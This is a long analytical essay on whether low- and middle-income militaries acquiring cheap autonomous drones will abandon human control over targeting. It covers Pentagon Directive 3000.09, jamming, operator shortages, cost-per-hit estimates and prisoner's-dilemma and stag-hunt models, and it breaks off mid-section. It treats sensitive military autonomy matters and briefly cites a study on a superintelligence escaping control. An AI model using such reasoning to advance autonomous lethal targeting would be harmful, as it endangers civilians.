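# Will smaller militaries that acquire autonomous weapons drop human control?

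## What human-control rules require and where the pressure on them comes from

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The idea predates the current wave of AI. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars on its own in the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) classes it as arguably autonomous under the US military's current definition. Drones have since become more numerous and cheaper. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands every month, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, and The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* puts the cheapest attack drones at about $400 each.

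A person still controls or supervises most armed drones. But armies have reasons to let weapons select targets on their own when they are short of trained operators, face large numbers of drones, or fight under jamming, the radio interference that cuts a drone's link to its operator or to satellite navigation. These pressures work against human-control requirements, which are laws, orders or doctrines that specify which decisions about an attack a person must make. Diplomats have discussed such requirements at the United Nations for more than a decade without agreeing on a treaty. Whether poorer states will keep human control as their armed forces acquire cheap autonomous drones is an open question, and the answer depends partly on which decisions count as control.

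### Three decisions in one attack

Suppose a brigade wants to stop enemy vehicles from using a road ten kilometres behind the front. It sends a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target or receives one from an operator, then dives on it. Before launch, somebody limits the attack to military trucks and armour on one stretch of the road for the next forty minutes. Once the munition is overhead, a person or a machine picks the particular vehicle to hit, a step called target selection. A person may then have to approve the strike, or may have the power to stop it.

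The usual terms describe how many of these decisions a person keeps. With a person *in the loop*, the munition sends back its picture and waits for an operator to approve a strike on the truck, which software may have highlighted on the screen. With a person *on the loop*, the munition picks the truck and starts its dive unaided, while an operator watches and can call it off. With people *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene after launch, and a person has decided only the bounds.

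Jamming makes this scheme harder to apply to the many drones that carry terminal guidance, software that steers the weapon through its last stretch to a target a person has already chosen. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600, for instance, could keep chasing a selected target after losing their data link. Nobody can stop such a drone in its final seconds, but a person has still chosen the target and approved the attack. Letting software search for its own target gives up much more human control, and a news report about "AI drones" can refer to either capability.

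The hardware also does not determine which category a weapon belongs in. Anduril, an American defence company, makes a drone called the Altius that can recognise and track targets and carry out a whole mission by itself. The company has marketed it with an operator on the loop. But according to Just Security's account of a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, the operator must in practice still decide whether to attack or abort, which puts a person in the loop. An army that owns such a weapon keeps human control by choice and can drop it without buying anything new.

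### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The best-known human-control requirement is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09 and first issued in 2012. Its central requirement is that a weapon's design lets the people who command and operate it exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment."

The American directive does not require a person to approve every strike, though many people think it does. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) complained that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders keep citing a requirement for a human in the loop that does not exist. Lawfare corrects a related mistake, noting that the directive only sets out when a design needs extra review and bans no type of weapon.

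Commanders can exercise judgment early, when they set the weapon's limits. The directive requires designers to build weapons that complete an attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and that otherwise break off or get further input from the operator. According to the Federalist Society's *Advancements in Drone Warfare Create New Challenges in Fielding Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, launching a drone with preset limits of time and place may satisfy the rule even if no one intervenes during the flight. On that reading, the munition over the road could search for trucks on its own and still comply, provided it had passed its reviews and tests.

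Whether a weapon needs those reviews depends on how its targets are selected. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not, so the same munition is semi-autonomous when sent against a column that scouts have spotted and autonomous when sent against any tank of that model in a valley. Some cases are harder to classify. Just Security describes a hypothetical swarm of drones launched at a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the swarm arrives, it is unclear under the directive whether the drones may search for them one by one.

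Autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The officials must confirm, among other things, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon and that testers have tried it under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack are exempt if they fire only at objects, not people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the officials' review in cases of "urgent military need", which an army under jamming would claim.

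Nobody has defined the "appropriate" human judgment that the Pentagon's directive requires. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the phrase from 2012 without clarifying it. American diplomats had defended the vagueness at the UN in 2016, arguing that the right amount of human judgment depends on where a weapon operates. That is a fair point when comparing an anti-missile gun on a ship with a drone over a town, but it leaves commanders with little guidance where they need it most. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) highlights the directive's ambiguity in jammed environments and calls for a memorandum on when weapons may operate without a human in the loop.

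The Pentagon's 2023 directive may not stay in force much longer. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. No new version appears to have been made public by early December, so the Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished the update without publishing it. The 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can read. Separately, a Senate committee's draft defence bill, which the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes, would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. It would also add specific requirements, such as a means for operators to terminate an attack and records of how a weapon selected its targets. The draft also urges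 the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

### Where the pressure comes from

Keeping a person in the decision has drawbacks, and recent fighting has made them worse. A drone that must wait for approval over a radio link is useless once the enemy jams the link. People are also scarce. According to CSIS, a single hit by an FPV drone (a small, cheap drone that a pilot flies through its own camera and usually crashes into its target) involves three to six people. They include a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who orders the attack. The enemy hunts these teams, and one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to seventy percent of its drone operators in a week.

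The volume of potential targets also puts pressure on human control. Ukraine's Avengers software, which searches drone and camera footage for Russian equipment, can identify up to 12,000 items a week, or roughly one every fifty seconds. People still validate the targets, but The Cipher Brief doubts that they can keep doing so meaningfully at that rate, and warns of exhausted analysts who "rubber-stamp" the software's results. Ukraine already lets its Octopus interceptor attack incoming drones without a person approving each shot, because waiting for approval during a mass raid could lose more lives than it saved.

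These pressures fall almost entirely on target selection and strike approval, because a commander can set the bounds before launch with no radio link or extra staff. A military under considerable pressure can therefore still formally comply with a rule that requires only human judgment somewhere in the process, as the American one does, while limiting the person's role to setting the bounds, the earliest and most general of the three decisions.

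The pressure to drop human control has limits. Fully autonomous attack remains rare even in Ukraine, and militaries can get around jamming without autonomy by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot connected but reduces range. Autonomous weapons also misread their surroundings and can hit the wrong thing, so commanders have selfish reasons to be cautious. Even so, officers at the front may come to see removing people from the loop as a practical necessity and do it before their superiors approve, according to Small Wars Journal.

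A leading military also faces pressure on human control from peacetime politics. In February 2026 the Pentagon fell out publicly with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal court in California ruled in August that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on 25 September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). The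 June memorandum had directed agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or alter an AI system on which American forces depend.

The dispute was over whether the supplier or the government may set limits, and it did not change the directive. It is weak evidence that the Pentagon wants to drop human control, since any defence ministry would resist a vendor's veto, whatever the subject. It does show that a military with a detailed rule of its own refused a stricter one from outside.

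### Smaller militaries and the rules they have published

Smaller militaries here are the armed forces of low- and middle-income states, such as Ethiopia, Mali, Nigeria and Azerbaijan, that mostly buy or assemble their drones and do not lead in developing them. Their distinguishing feature is that someone else usually decides what their drones can do, whatever the size of their armies. Ukraine is excluded because it now leads in drone development, although much of the evidence about pressure on human-control rules comes from its war.

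Turkey and Iran also fall outside it, whatever their income, and matter mainly as suppliers. Iran designed the Shahed, a long-range attack drone, and Russia launches its own versions at Ukrainian cities. The Turkish firm STM makes the Kargu-2, which Libyan government forces used against retreating rivals, as a UN report revealed in 2021. Some analysts believe the drone attacked with no link to an operator, but STM disputes that it acted autonomously.

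No one seems to have counted how many smaller militaries have published a human-control requirement. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, finds three different policy formulations among Australia's coalition partners, including the American and British ones, so the Federalist Society article overstates the case when it calls the American directive a "one-of-a-kind publicly available policy". But these partners are wealthy allies with staffs of military lawyers, and smaller militaries have probably published few comparable documents. Some may have unpublished orders, since armies commonly keep their rules of engagement secret. A country's speech at the UN in favour of human control does not bind its brigade commanders.

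Importing an American weapon would not fill the gap. Directive 3000.09 applies only to the Department of Defense, and it allows foreign sales of autonomous weapons under the ordinary approval process for arms transfers. A buyer would get the control screen and the off switch that the directive obliged the designers to include, but would not be bound by its requirements for senior reviews, operator training and "appropriate" judgment in using the weapon.

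### Three ways of dropping human control

"Dropping human control" can mean that a state repeals a written rule, never adopts one, or keeps one that its forces ignore. Each leaves different evidence, and a forecast that is right about one may be wrong about the others.

Repeal of a human-control rule is the easiest way of dropping control to see, because the text changes. Repeal includes rewriting a document to take a decision away from a person while keeping its title, so the pending revision of the American directive deserves attention. But a military can only repeal a rule it has, and for most smaller militaries there is no sign of one.

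A state that never adopts a human-control rule makes no news. The lack of a rule does no harm while every drone in the inventory needs a pilot, because a person has to be in control anyway. That changes when the state buys a weapon that can select its own targets, or when a supplier's software update adds that ability to drones already in service. Human control can then lapse without a vote in parliament or a general's signature, because no written rule requires it.

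The hardest case to establish is one in which a military has a rule but ignores it in practice. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a mild example: a congressional watchdog found in October that military AI projects, including weapons, do not always adhere closely to the Pentagon's own AI guidelines. Those guidelines are broader than Directive 3000.09, so the findings don't prove that anyone has broken the directive. US auditors can investigate such lapses and journalists can publish the results, but neither can do so in many smaller states.

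Governments also have some reason to keep human-control rules on paper after abandoning them in practice. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries for *Beyond Killer Robots* and found that fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular military use of AI in every one. None of the nine has a smaller military, so the result may not apply to countries that do. *Beyond Killer Robots* also argues that a person formally in the loop has little control unless that person can follow what the system is doing and step in when it goes wrong. An operator who approves a target every few seconds complies with the letter of an in-the-loop rule but may exercise no judgment. If a drone has cut its link and searched alone, there may be no operator's log or video to show investigators who or what chose the target.

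## The case that the pressure will spread

Some analysts expect human control to erode well beyond Ukraine and Russia, because armies copy what works. Gerald Mako, a Cambridge-affiliated researcher writing in Small Wars Journal, thinks the first state to make fully autonomous strikes routine will change what every other state expects. Mako argues that once the weapons prove effective in combat, pressure to adopt them builds quickly, even on governments that would rather keep people in the decision. The weapons specialist McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, thinks a battlefield could plausibly have hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones within a few years. She worries that the incentives will "completely push aside" human decisions about proportionate force and sparing civilians.

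Mako is advising Washington, and McAuliffe writes about the war between Russia and Ukraine. Two academic papers are more directly relevant to poorer states. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argued that "second- or third-tier" states could already build crude autonomous weapons from existing technology. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that militaries test AI in wars outside the great powers, and that both the technology and the habit of using it spread from there. They are concerned with catastrophic risk, so using their argument to forecast drone rules in smaller militaries requires a further inference.

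### Jamming, scarce operators and massed attacks

Jamming a drone's radio link does not stop the drone if it can operate without one. Altmann and Sauer listed this advantage in 2017, adding that such a drone is protected against hijacking and harder to detect because it can stay radio silent. They gave more weight to delay, since a remotely controlled weapon has to wait for its signal and its operator while an autonomous opponent does not. Their main example was combat between fast, advanced drones, which few smaller militaries will see soon. Jamming is a more realistic problem for them, but it creates pressure to drop human control only if their enemies have jammers, however cheap autonomy becomes. Developers were working on rifle-sized jammers by 2017, so even a poor state's enemies could plausibly get them.

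The second mechanism is a shortage of people. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* says that Ukraine is running out of soldiers and Russia is struggling to replace its losses. Ukraine's former top commander, Valeriy Zaluzhnyi, has said the country must win the race for full autonomy by 2027. The 2026 paper *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* predicts that military leaders will "inevitably conclude" that AI should replace human operators, because it is faster and potentially cheaper.

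Smaller militaries will not inevitably drop human control. Altmann and Sauer, who also worry about the pressure to do so, point out that autonomous weapons could fire on their own side faster than anyone could intervene, which gives commanders a reason to keep a person as a fail-safe.

For poorer states, the shortage argument is strongest where a long war has worn down the government. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that fragile states may use AI to fill administrative, intelligence and decision-making jobs that people used to do, and may remove human-in-the-loop limits as they do so. They call this plausible but dependent on context, and accept that AI could instead help officials supervise more. They are also describing more capable systems than a drone that recognises trucks. Many smaller militaries have plenty of soldiers, so any shortage is likely to be of trained pilots and technicians.

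The third mechanism is massed attacks, which leave too little time for human approval. If sixty drones arrive over five minutes, a single person approving each shot has five seconds per drone. Altmann and Sauer expected attackers to use large numbers to overwhelm defences, and cited an American test in October 2016 in which 103 small drones flew as a swarm. Mako expects that if one army fields swarms that attack without approval, its rivals will feel compelled to automate their defences.

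Both works compare the danger to a "flash crash", a sudden market collapse driven by trading software. In the American crash of May 2010, automatic circuit breakers halted trading. Two hostile armies have no authority above them that could impose a similar halt. Altmann and Sauer warn that software could mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and start a fight that nobody ordered.

Automated defence, however, threatens human control less than it first appears to. Shooting down drones means attacking objects, and the American directive exempts supervised defences of that kind from senior review. A state could automate its air defence and still require a person to approve every strike on a vehicle or a soldier. The risk is that automation will spread from shooting down drones to attacking people. Some defensive systems already fire back at the source of an attack, as Altmann and Sauer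 note, and people are usually there.

### How rivals and clients copy

Copying, the fourth mechanism, would spread the other three to other countries. The war in Ukraine is a simple example, though it involves drones in general. Ukraine, which was outnumbered, turned to drones early and forced Russia to follow, according to the US Army War College's journal War Room (2025). The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) reports that both governments have since kept spending more to stay ahead of each other.

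Autonomy should be easier to copy than most military advantages. Altmann and Sauer contrast it with nuclear weapons, which need ores, centrifuges and a large state programme. Autonomy depends mainly on software, which others can copy at almost no cost or steal over a network, and much of the hardware has civilian uses. In 2017 they thought a remotely controlled combat drone could already be made to fire when a simple program recognised a pattern. They argued that any country developing its own armed drones could do some version of this, and the number of such countries had risen from two in 2001 to ten in 2016. They concluded that if a leading state deployed autonomous weapons, others would very likely follow.

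Kempkey and colleagues also describe how battlefield lessons spread. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea now share lessons from the war, develop systems together and coordinate purchases. Iran uses what it learns from tests of its Shahed drones in Ukraine to improve the systems it later gives to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. Lessons can also spread through new alliances. Three military governments in the Sahel expelled French forces and turned to Russian paramilitaries, and cheap drones make it easier for a new patron to replace an old one. An army that learns drone warfare from a patron may also adopt the patron's habits about human control, although Kempkey and colleagues do not make that argument.

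They do argue that norms erode when armies use autonomous weapons in wars where no rules restrain them, because the practice becomes normal faster than diplomats can write treaties. A guest commentator who reported from Ukrainian drone units makes a related complaint in AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* (2025), that the distinction between civilians and combatants is being lost. Most smaller militaries have no published human-control requirement to erode, but they could lose the expectation that they ought to write one.

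Norms can weaken before anyone has established the facts. Mako observes that even disputed claims can influence doctrine and purchases, and the reports from Ukraine are an example. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) states as fact that autonomous weapons have killed soldiers in eastern Ukraine and three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. But Kyiv has not confirmed the test in which the soldiers reportedly died, and Kempkey and colleagues, writing in August, still knew of no operational use of swarms that select and attack targets without human input. A defence minister elsewhere may not wait for the disagreement to be resolved, particularly when President Zelenskyy is warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as next year (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

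The evidence for copying is much stronger for drones than for autonomy. Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, and cartel members have reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly FPV drones. But the attacks grew before the reported infiltration, and Kempkey and colleagues say that human skill, not AI, has spread this way so far. They also concede that much of the current spending on autonomous systems may have little to do with any particular war. They are confident about the direction of change but not its size, and that confidence depends on capable AI reaching these armies.

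### What a hit costs

Smaller militaries have tight budgets, which is one reason to expect them to adopt autonomous features that save money. Suppose, for illustration, that an army launches a hundred piloted drones at $500 each and 15% of them hit. It spends $50,000 for fifteen hits, or $3,333 per hit. If a $100 terminal guidance module raises the hit rate to 60%, the army spends $60,000 for sixty hits, or $1,000 per hit. The module would pay for itself at any hit rate above 18%, so the army would have good reason to buy it even if the seller had greatly overstated the hit rate.

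The army can make this saving without giving up target selection, since the pilot still chooses the truck. Ukraine's development has broadly followed this path. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports significant progress in partial autonomy, especially in the air, while human oversight "remains critical in engagement decisions." Poor armies that buy guidance modules would therefore not necessarily drop human control.

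Militaries need some further reason to remove the person from target selection, and one possible reason is that each operator could launch more drones. Suppose a crew flies ten guided drones a day, one at a time, and makes six hits at $1,000 per hit. If the drones search for their own targets, the same crew might launch forty. Software that has to find a vehicle as well as follow it will probably fail more often, so assume that 40% hit. The crew would then make sixteen hits a day, but each hit would cost $1,500.

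On these numbers, dropping human target selection raises the cost of a hit by half and multiplies the hits per crew by about 2.7. That makes it worthwhile for an army short of crews but not for one short of money. If two of the sixteen drones hit the wrong vehicle, the crew still destroys more than twice as many enemy vehicles as before, and a commander who suffers no consequences for the two mistakes will see little reason to return to human target selection.

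An army can get part of this gain while people still choose the targets. Kempkey and colleagues report that by 2025 some Ukrainian units were using software that let one operator designate a target for a group of drones, which then coordinated the strike among themselves. This helps less when each drone needs a different target.

The other possible source of pressure is the need to strike beyond radio range, where a person cannot pilot a drone. A person can still choose a fixed target such as a bridge or a fuel depot before launch, and the drone can strike it without selecting a target itself. But a moving convoy will have changed position by the time the drone arrives. Relays can extend the link, but where they fail, the army must either let the drone choose its target or forgo the attack. Removing the person therefore helps most against mobile targets deep behind the front, which an army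 fighting small bands near its own bases may rarely need to attack.

### A game between two rivals

The copying argument depends on what each government expects its rival to do, which a simple game can make precise. Two hostile states each decide whether to keep human control over target selection or drop it. Let *b* be the edge a state gains by dropping control alone, *e* the cost of the errors its autonomous weapons then make, and *v* the loss it suffers if it keeps control while its rival drops it. If both drop control, assume that their advantages cancel out and each is left with the errors. Measured against a starting point where both keep control, each state's result is:

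| | Rival keeps control | Rival drops control |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps control | 0 | −*v* |
| State drops control | *b* − *e* | −*e* |

If *b* = 2, *v* = 6 and errors do little harm (*e* = 1), a state whose rival keeps control gets 1 by dropping it and 0 by keeping it. If the rival drops control, the state gets −1 by dropping it too and −6 by keeping it. Each state does better by dropping control whatever the other does, so both drop it and end up at −1, although both could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever *b* and *v* are both larger than *e*.

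Now suppose errors do more harm, with *e* = 3. Dropping control alone yields −1, so a state that trusts its rival to keep control will keep it too. But if the rival drops control, keeping it yields −6 and dropping it yields −3. It is therefore stable for both states to keep control and also for both to drop it, which is true whenever *e* is between *b* and *v*. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. Dasdan (2026) notes in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed arms rivalries both as prisoner's dilemmas and as stag hunts. If *e* exceeds both *b* and *v*, neither state drops control.

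In the stag hunt with *b* = 2, *e* = 3 and *v* = 6, a state does better to drop control once it puts the chance that its rival has done so above one in four. A human-controlled drone and an autonomous one may look identical from outside, as Altmann and Sauer point out, and the difference may be one checkbox on a screen. An unconfirmed report could therefore push a nervous government past that threshold, so Mako's point about disputed claims bears on decisions about human control as well as on publicity.

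Writers who expect the pressure to spread do not all assume the same game. McAuliffe's fear that battlefield incentives will displace human decisions fits the prisoner's dilemma, since it leaves little room for either side to hold back. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which poses strategic dilemmas to AI models, explicitly uses that game in a scenario where the defence minister of a mid-sized state must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. The minister's worst outcome is to accept limits while the rival quietly accelerates. But these payoffs are assumptions built into the benchmark, so the scenario is not evidence that real ministers face them.

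Mako seems to have the stag hunt in mind for most countries, because he describes states that would prefer to keep human control but give it up under pressure from others. In a 2016 statement that Altmann and Sauer quote, Bob Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, similarly said the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines but might have to reconsider if a competitor were more willing to. Altmann and Sauer share Work's concern about a rival dropping control first, but they also describe autonomous speed as a decisive advantage, which would tempt a state to drop control even if no other state had.

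Credible reassurance that the rival has kept control could stop the spread in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma each state must also expect a penalty for dropping it. Repeated dealings can supply that penalty if each side can detect a breach and cares enough about the future. With *b* = 2 and *e* = 1, a threat to abandon restraint permanently works if each state notices a breach at once and values the next period at least half as much as the present one. If discovery takes ten periods, each must value the next period at least about 93% as much. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that each nation insist on human control in its adversaries' forces. A government would want this because, as the table shows, a state always does better when its rival keeps control, but the rival has no reason to agree unless the demand applies to both sides.

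This game does not apply to many smaller militaries. An army fighting insurgents who have no autonomous weapons has no rival to copy, so *v* is close to zero and the decision depends on whether *b* exceeds *e*. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that their escalation mechanisms would not operate against an opponent without such weapons. About 5% of pairs of states account for a disproportionate share of wars, according to research that Kempkey and colleagues cite, so pressure from a rival should be concentrated in a few places, such as the border between Armenia and Azerbaijan.

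The cost of errors, *e*, is therefore the most important quantity for these states, and it could rise or fall. War may make leaders more cautious about unpredictable weapons, as Kempkey and colleagues recognise, because a failure could be militarily or politically disastrous. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a study of the race to build superintelligent AI, finds that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest if losing control would harm that state enough, and treats this harm as the key variable. But a superintelligence that escaped control would endanger the government that built it, whereas a drone that attacks the wrong truck mostly harms the people inside, and *e* counts only the harm to the government. Where the government faces no consequences from courts, newspapers or elections for such mistakes, even a small military edge could make dropping human control attractive.

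## The case that most smaller militaries will keep a human in the decision

Some scholars doubt that smaller militaries will soon fight the way Ukraine does, mainly because armies often fail to copy a new way of fighting even after they have seen it work.

People who doubt that smaller militaries will drop human control may be making either of two forecasts. One is that these militaries will be slow to acquire weapons that select their own targets. The other is that they will acquire them but still have a person choose each target. An army whose drones all need pilots has not yet had to decide whether to give up human control, yet people often treat slow acquisition as evidence that militaries will keep it.

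### What adoption takes besides money

Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argued that whether a state adopts a military innovation depends on what it costs and how much the armed forces must change to use it. Horowitz, who later oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, calls this adoption-capacity theory. *Financial intensity* covers the unit price and whether civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. *Organisational capital* is an army's capacity to change its recruitment, training and doctrine. Horowitz expects forces to be more open to change if they are young, spend heavily on research and define their main task broadly.

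Aircraft carriers demand a lot of both money and reorganisation, and few navies operate them well. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. Nuclear weapons are expensive but need little reorganisation, so money has been the main barrier. According to a review of Horowitz's book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, that barrier has fallen over time. Suicide bombing costs very little, but a group has to reorganise around losing its own members. According to Horowitz's dissertation on the same subject, this explains why the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, both old and previously successful, never adopted it, while al-Qaeda did.

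A cheap attack drone resembles suicide bombing more than an aircraft carrier in what it requires of the force that adopts it, although this is an inference and not one of Horowitz's cases. The Nigerian firm Epsilon sells one-way attack drones for just under $1,000 without explosives, according to AFP's *African militaries eye lighter, cheaper drones*. A set of three Turkish TB2s, the larger reusable drones that many African states fly, costs about $6 million. But the low price excludes most of what makes small drones effective. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025), in *Ukraine's Drone Ecosystem and the Defence of Europe*, note that the usual $500 figure for an FPV drone leaves out labour, which Ukrainian volunteers often provide for free. They credit Ukraine's results more to its network of soldiers, volunteers and drone schools than to the drone itself.

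The theory predicts that an innovation that is cheap but hard to organise around will have fewer adopters than its price suggests, and that small, flexible organisations will have an advantage over rich ones. Drone use in the Sahel fits this so far. *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) examines 245 drone attacks by armed groups there and in neighbouring countries. It reports no state-operated drones at the armies' forward posts, but ranks the Azawad Liberation Front, a rebel movement in northern Mali, among the most advanced non-state drone users in the world.

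The theory is less reliable when applied to a particular army. In a dispute over the terrorism cases, critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF argued that size would be a better measure of an organisation's flexibility than age, which Horowitz uses. An old but small army would count as rigid on Horowitz's measure and flexible on theirs.

*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) applies the theory to AI but leaves open how fast military uses will spread. Training an algorithm takes a great deal of computing power, but running a finished one takes much less. Military AI should spread quickly if armies can adapt commercial versions, but the leading militaries should keep their advantage for longer if armies need versions hardened against jamming and hacking. For target recognition on small drones, later evidence suggests fast spread. The US Army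 War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* describes how Russia used smuggled Western parts, including Nvidia's small Jetson computers, to give its Lancet loitering munition autonomous targeting despite limited access to advanced manufacturing.

Cheap modules may also reduce the organisational capital an army needs. A drone that finds its own target needs a less skilled pilot, so an army that cannot train drone pilots well may find the autonomous version easier to adopt than the piloted one. This too is an inference, but it uses the theory's own concepts. Low organisational capital could slow the adoption of drones in general and still favour autonomy among the drones that armies do adopt.

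### The forecast that drone warfare would not spread

Gilli and Gilli were more sceptical than Horowitz in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016). They argued that building advanced drones takes laboratories, test facilities and know-how that countries cannot easily borrow from other fields, and that using them takes organisation and infrastructure. They tested this on loitering munitions, surveillance drones and unmanned combat aircraft, and found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled. France spent almost fifteen years trying to build long-range surveillance drones before it decided to buy American Reapers in 2013, they wrote in The Diplomat's *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016). An excerpt from their study, The Diplomat's *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?* (2016), estimates that a single high-end drone needs 300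 to 600 skilled staff on the ground and concludes that drone strikes "will not proliferate."

That forecast was wrong. Gilli and Gilli cited Turkey as a country that could not yet match the American Predator, then a twenty-year-old design, but Turkey's TB2 has since become the most popular drone of its type among African militaries. Kreuzer, in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare*, checked his own predictions after ten years and found more mixed results. As adoption-capacity theory had led him to expect, advanced strategic drones had spread little and tactical drones widely, but his projections about new exporters and counter-drone technology were wrong.

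Industrial limits matter little to states that import their drones, but organisational limits have been more persistent. The analyst Brendon Cannon, cited in ADF Magazine's *Military Drones Face Barriers in Africa* (2025), says that a lack of trained operators and communications towers makes large drones less useful in many African countries. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) studied three wars in which both sides' skills and equipment varied, and concluded that drones still depend on expensive support and highly trained people. Steckler, a US Army aviation officer writing for the Carnegie Endowment, expects barriers to slow even the American military's adoption of AI, and uses autonomous drones as an example.

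Cannon and Calcara et al. were writing about large aircraft, however, and a $1,000 drone needs much less support. An essay from the Hoover Institution rejects the view that drones remain out of reach for most states. It argues that even cheap drones can reshape a battlefield if an army uses them at scale and replaces and modifies them quickly, which again takes organisation.

All of this evidence is about slow or clumsy acquisition, and it does not show that a person will keep choosing the targets. A weak organisation with no test range and no weapons lawyers may skip the tests and legal review that the American directive requires and still launch the drone. Nobody seems to have documented a smaller military doing this with an autonomous weapon, but something similar has happened with piloted ones. Gilli and Gilli report that Iraq's first drone strike killed Iraqi soldiers instead of the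 Islamic State fighters it was meant for. They offer this as proof that owning drones is not the same as mastering them, and it also shows that an army may use drones before it has mastered them.

### Opponents who rarely jam

One reason an army that owns autonomous weapons might still leave target selection to people is that the radio link usually works. Cannon explains in allAfrica's *Africa's Drone Wars Are Growing* that insurgents in much of sub-Saharan Africa lack modern air defences, so drones can circle over them at little risk. Cannon is discussing how lethal drones are, and it is an inference that the same groups have few jammers and that operators can therefore stay connected and approve each strike. Countermeasures are rare even among governments, which have more money. Defenders used counter-drone equipment in only ten of the 245 attacks that Lyammouri and Milnes examined.

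Jammers are spreading, though. The Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitaries fighting Sudan's army, have received Chinese equipment that can cut drones off from their operators, according to Militarnyi's *Anti-Government Forces in Sudan Receive Chinese Wolves Team Electronic Warfare Systems*. Calcara and colleagues point out that an outside power can rebalance a drone-heavy war by giving its local allies such equipment and skilled people to run it. A government could therefore lose its secure radio links within months because a foreign government decided to equip its enemy.

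The government often does the jamming. ADF Magazine reports that Nigeria has deployed handheld jammers against insurgent drones. In Myanmar, jammers and supply problems have crippled the resistance's drone fleets, according to Deutsche Welle's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025). Insurgents therefore have a stronger reason than the army to adopt autonomy. Milnes and Lyammouri, quoted in ADF Magazine's *Drone Terror Rising* (2026), say that greater onboard autonomy could emerge if current trends continue. A smaller military might then face autonomous drones before it has needed any of its own.

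So far, however, the Azawad Liberation Front has responded to jamming by flying drones on fibre-optic cable. In a simulation by Lyammouri and Milnes, a site with integrated defences stopped about 90% of standard drones but only 51% of those on a cable. Horowitz expects militaries to be cautious, but he told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that last-mile autonomy becomes "an absolute necessity" under heavy jamming. Last-mile autonomy can, however, mean just that the drone steers itself to a target a pilot has chosen.

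Where jamming is weak, militaries are more likely to keep human control because they have one less reason to drop it. An army that wanted autonomy for another reason, such as a shortage of pilots, could still drop it.

### Cheap labour and scarce pilots

Horowitz observed in 2018 that rich countries with small populations or high wages, such as Australia and Canada, have trouble recruiting soldiers and are drawn to machines that can replace them. We can infer that an army gains less by replacing soldiers where their wages are low.

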